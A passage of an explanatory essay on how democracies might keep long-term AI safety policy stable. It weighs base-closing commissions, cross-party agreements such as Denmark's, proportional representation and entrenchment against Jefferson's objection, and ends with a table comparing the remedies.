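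Other commissions have worked by taking a painful choice away from legislators. After the Cold War, almost everyone in Congress wanted to close some military bases, but members fought to save those in their own district or state. Congress therefore let an independent commission draw up a list of closures, which Congress could reject only as a whole. The United States closed bases this way in several rounds up to 2005, but Congress then refused repeated requests for another round. The method solves Mancur Olson's problem of scattered benefits and concentrated costs, provided that members already agree on the goal.

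A cross-party body doesn't necessarily favour caution. In 1983 the Scowcroft Commission, which had members from both parties, rescued Ronald Reagan's MX missile by linking it to arms talks and a smaller missile. Moderate Democrats then helped to release the money. The National Security Commission on AI, led by a former head of Google, reported in 2021. Its recommendations were largely about staying ahead of China, and many became law.

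American attempts at a broader agreement on AI have been short-lived. In December 2024 a House task force of 12 Republicans and 12 Democrats published 89 recommendations, then disbanded when that Congress ended. Five months later the House passed its budget bill, which included the ten-year ban on state AI laws, almost entirely on party lines. A 2023 bill would have created a commission of 20 experts, half chosen by each party, but it never reached a vote.

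Until recently, there were no talks for a Senate observer group on AI to attend. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to open a channel for reporting incidents, but they agreed nothing about slowing development. If that dialogue becomes a negotiation, a few trusted hawkish senators from each party could usefully attend from the start, since any treaty would need their colleagues' votes.

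Denmark has a stronger arrangement, based on custom rather than law. Parties that support a major policy often sign a written agreement. While it lasts, no signatory may change the policy without the others' consent, even after winning an election. A party that wants to leave must announce this before an election and can act on it only afterwards. In 2018 every party in the Danish parliament signed an agreement on energy, and it remained in force when the government changed hands a year later. The custom holds because Danish governments rarely have a majority, so a party that breaks an agreement will soon need the support of other parties. An American majority leader would risk much less by breaking one.

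### Would proportional representation help?

Under proportional representation, a party with 20% of the votes gets about 20% of the seats. Several parties usually win seats, so they have to form coalitions, and an opponent at one election may be a partner after the next. In *American Affective Polarization in Comparative Perspective* (2020), Noam Gidron, James Adams and Will Horne compared 20 Western democracies and found more dislike between parties' supporters in countries with winner-take-all elections, and in countries where unemployment and inequality were high.

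Proportional systems may also prevent sudden reversals of policy. In 2024 Labour won 63% of the seats in the House of Commons with 34% of the vote. Another party could repeal the Climate Change Act after a similar win. Under proportional rules, the parties in favour of repeal would together need close to half the vote.

This evidence doesn't prove that changing a country's voting system would make it friendlier. Countries didn't adopt their systems at random, and those where rival groups were already used to compromise may have been more willing to share power. Twenty countries also differ in too many other ways for a statistician to separate the effect of the voting system from that of history, religion or wealth.

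Trends over time raise further doubts about whether proportional representation reduces partisan hostility. Levi Boxell, Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro followed nine countries over four decades in *Cross-Country Trends in Affective Polarization* (2020). Hostility rose fastest in the United States, but the country had the same winner-take-all elections in 1980, when hostility was much milder. It fell in Britain and Australia, which elect their lower houses from single-member districts. It rose in Switzerland, which has had proportional representation for a century, and in New Zealand, which adopted it in 1996. Israel has one of the most proportional systems, but its post of commissioner for future generations lasted five years.

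Electoral reform would also change only part of the American system. Congress could allow proportional elections to the House by ordinary law, but these would not work for the Senate or the presidency, because a state elects one senator at a time and the country elects one president. Members of Congress may also have little reason to pass such a law, since they won their seats under the current rules.

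### The case against binding later voters

In a 1789 letter to James Madison, Thomas Jefferson argued that the earth belongs to the living and that no generation has the right to bind the next. He wanted every law to lapse after 19 years, roughly how long he calculated a majority of the adults who made it would survive. Madison replied that later generations also inherit benefits, which they can fairly help pay for, and that nobody would be sure of their rights if laws kept expiring.

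Germany shows how a binding rule can go wrong. In 2009 it wrote strict limits on government borrowing into its constitution, partly to protect future taxpayers, and any change needed two-thirds of parliament. The rule lasted 16 years and one change of chancellor. By 2025 the main parties wanted to spend far more on defence. They would not have had two-thirds in the newly elected parliament, so they recalled the old one and amended the constitution before the new members took their seats. This was legal, but it let politicians who had lost their seats decide the matter for their successors, which the rule's drafters had not intended.

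The objection is particularly strong for AI, because later voters will know much more about it. A law that entrenched today's best guess about dangerous models could oblige a government in 2035 to guard against the wrong thing. Opponents of safety rules can also use entrenchment. The ban on state AI laws that the Senate struck out in 2025 would have bound state legislators for ten years, and if one party learns to entrench safety rules, its opponents will learn from it how to block them in the same way.

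Supporters of entrenchment reply that some decisions bind later voters far more tightly than any law, because voters can repeal a treaty, but a generation that permits extinction leaves its successors no choices at all. This is a good answer when the danger is irreversible. But someone has to decide which dangers are, and voters who agree on the odds may still disagree about how much caution those odds justify.

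A law that binds governments to a procedure but leaves the outcome open avoids much of the dispute over constraining later voters. Such a law could require a government to publish an adviser's warning, respond to it and wait six months before repealing a safety rule. This would limit later voters' freedom very little, but it would also do very little to prevent repeal, as the fate of the Climate Change Act may soon show.

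### Speed, consent and repeal

| Remedy | Time to set up | Democratic standing | How a new government could end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commissioner or committee for the future | A year or two | Low for an appointed commissioner, higher for elected members | Leave the post empty or cut the budget |
| Targets with an independent adviser | About three years in Britain, from campaign to law | High at first, lower as the voters who chose them die or change their minds | Pass an ordinary repeal |
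| Scientific panel | Under a year from the UN's resolution to its first report | Little, but it only gives advice | Ignore it |
| Cross-party agreement | Months, if the parties are willing | High, because elected parties sign it and can leave after an election | Give notice and win the election |
| Proportional representation | Ten years in New Zealand, from official recommendation to first election | High if voters approve it in a referendum | Change the rules again, probably against the smaller parties' wishes |

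Electoral reform would probably take too long if the worst dangers from AI are expected within five years, so panels and cross-party talks are probably a better focus. There is time to try slower remedies if the dangers are expected over several decades, as with nuclear weapons, though the evidence that they would work is no better than for panels and talks.

The Danish custom best answers Jefferson's objection because a party can abandon a policy only after voters have had an election, which also stops it from dropping the policy on a whim. The custom is also the hardest to copy, because it needs parties that expect to depend on each other again, and Republicans and Democrats mostly expect to win outright or wait until they can.
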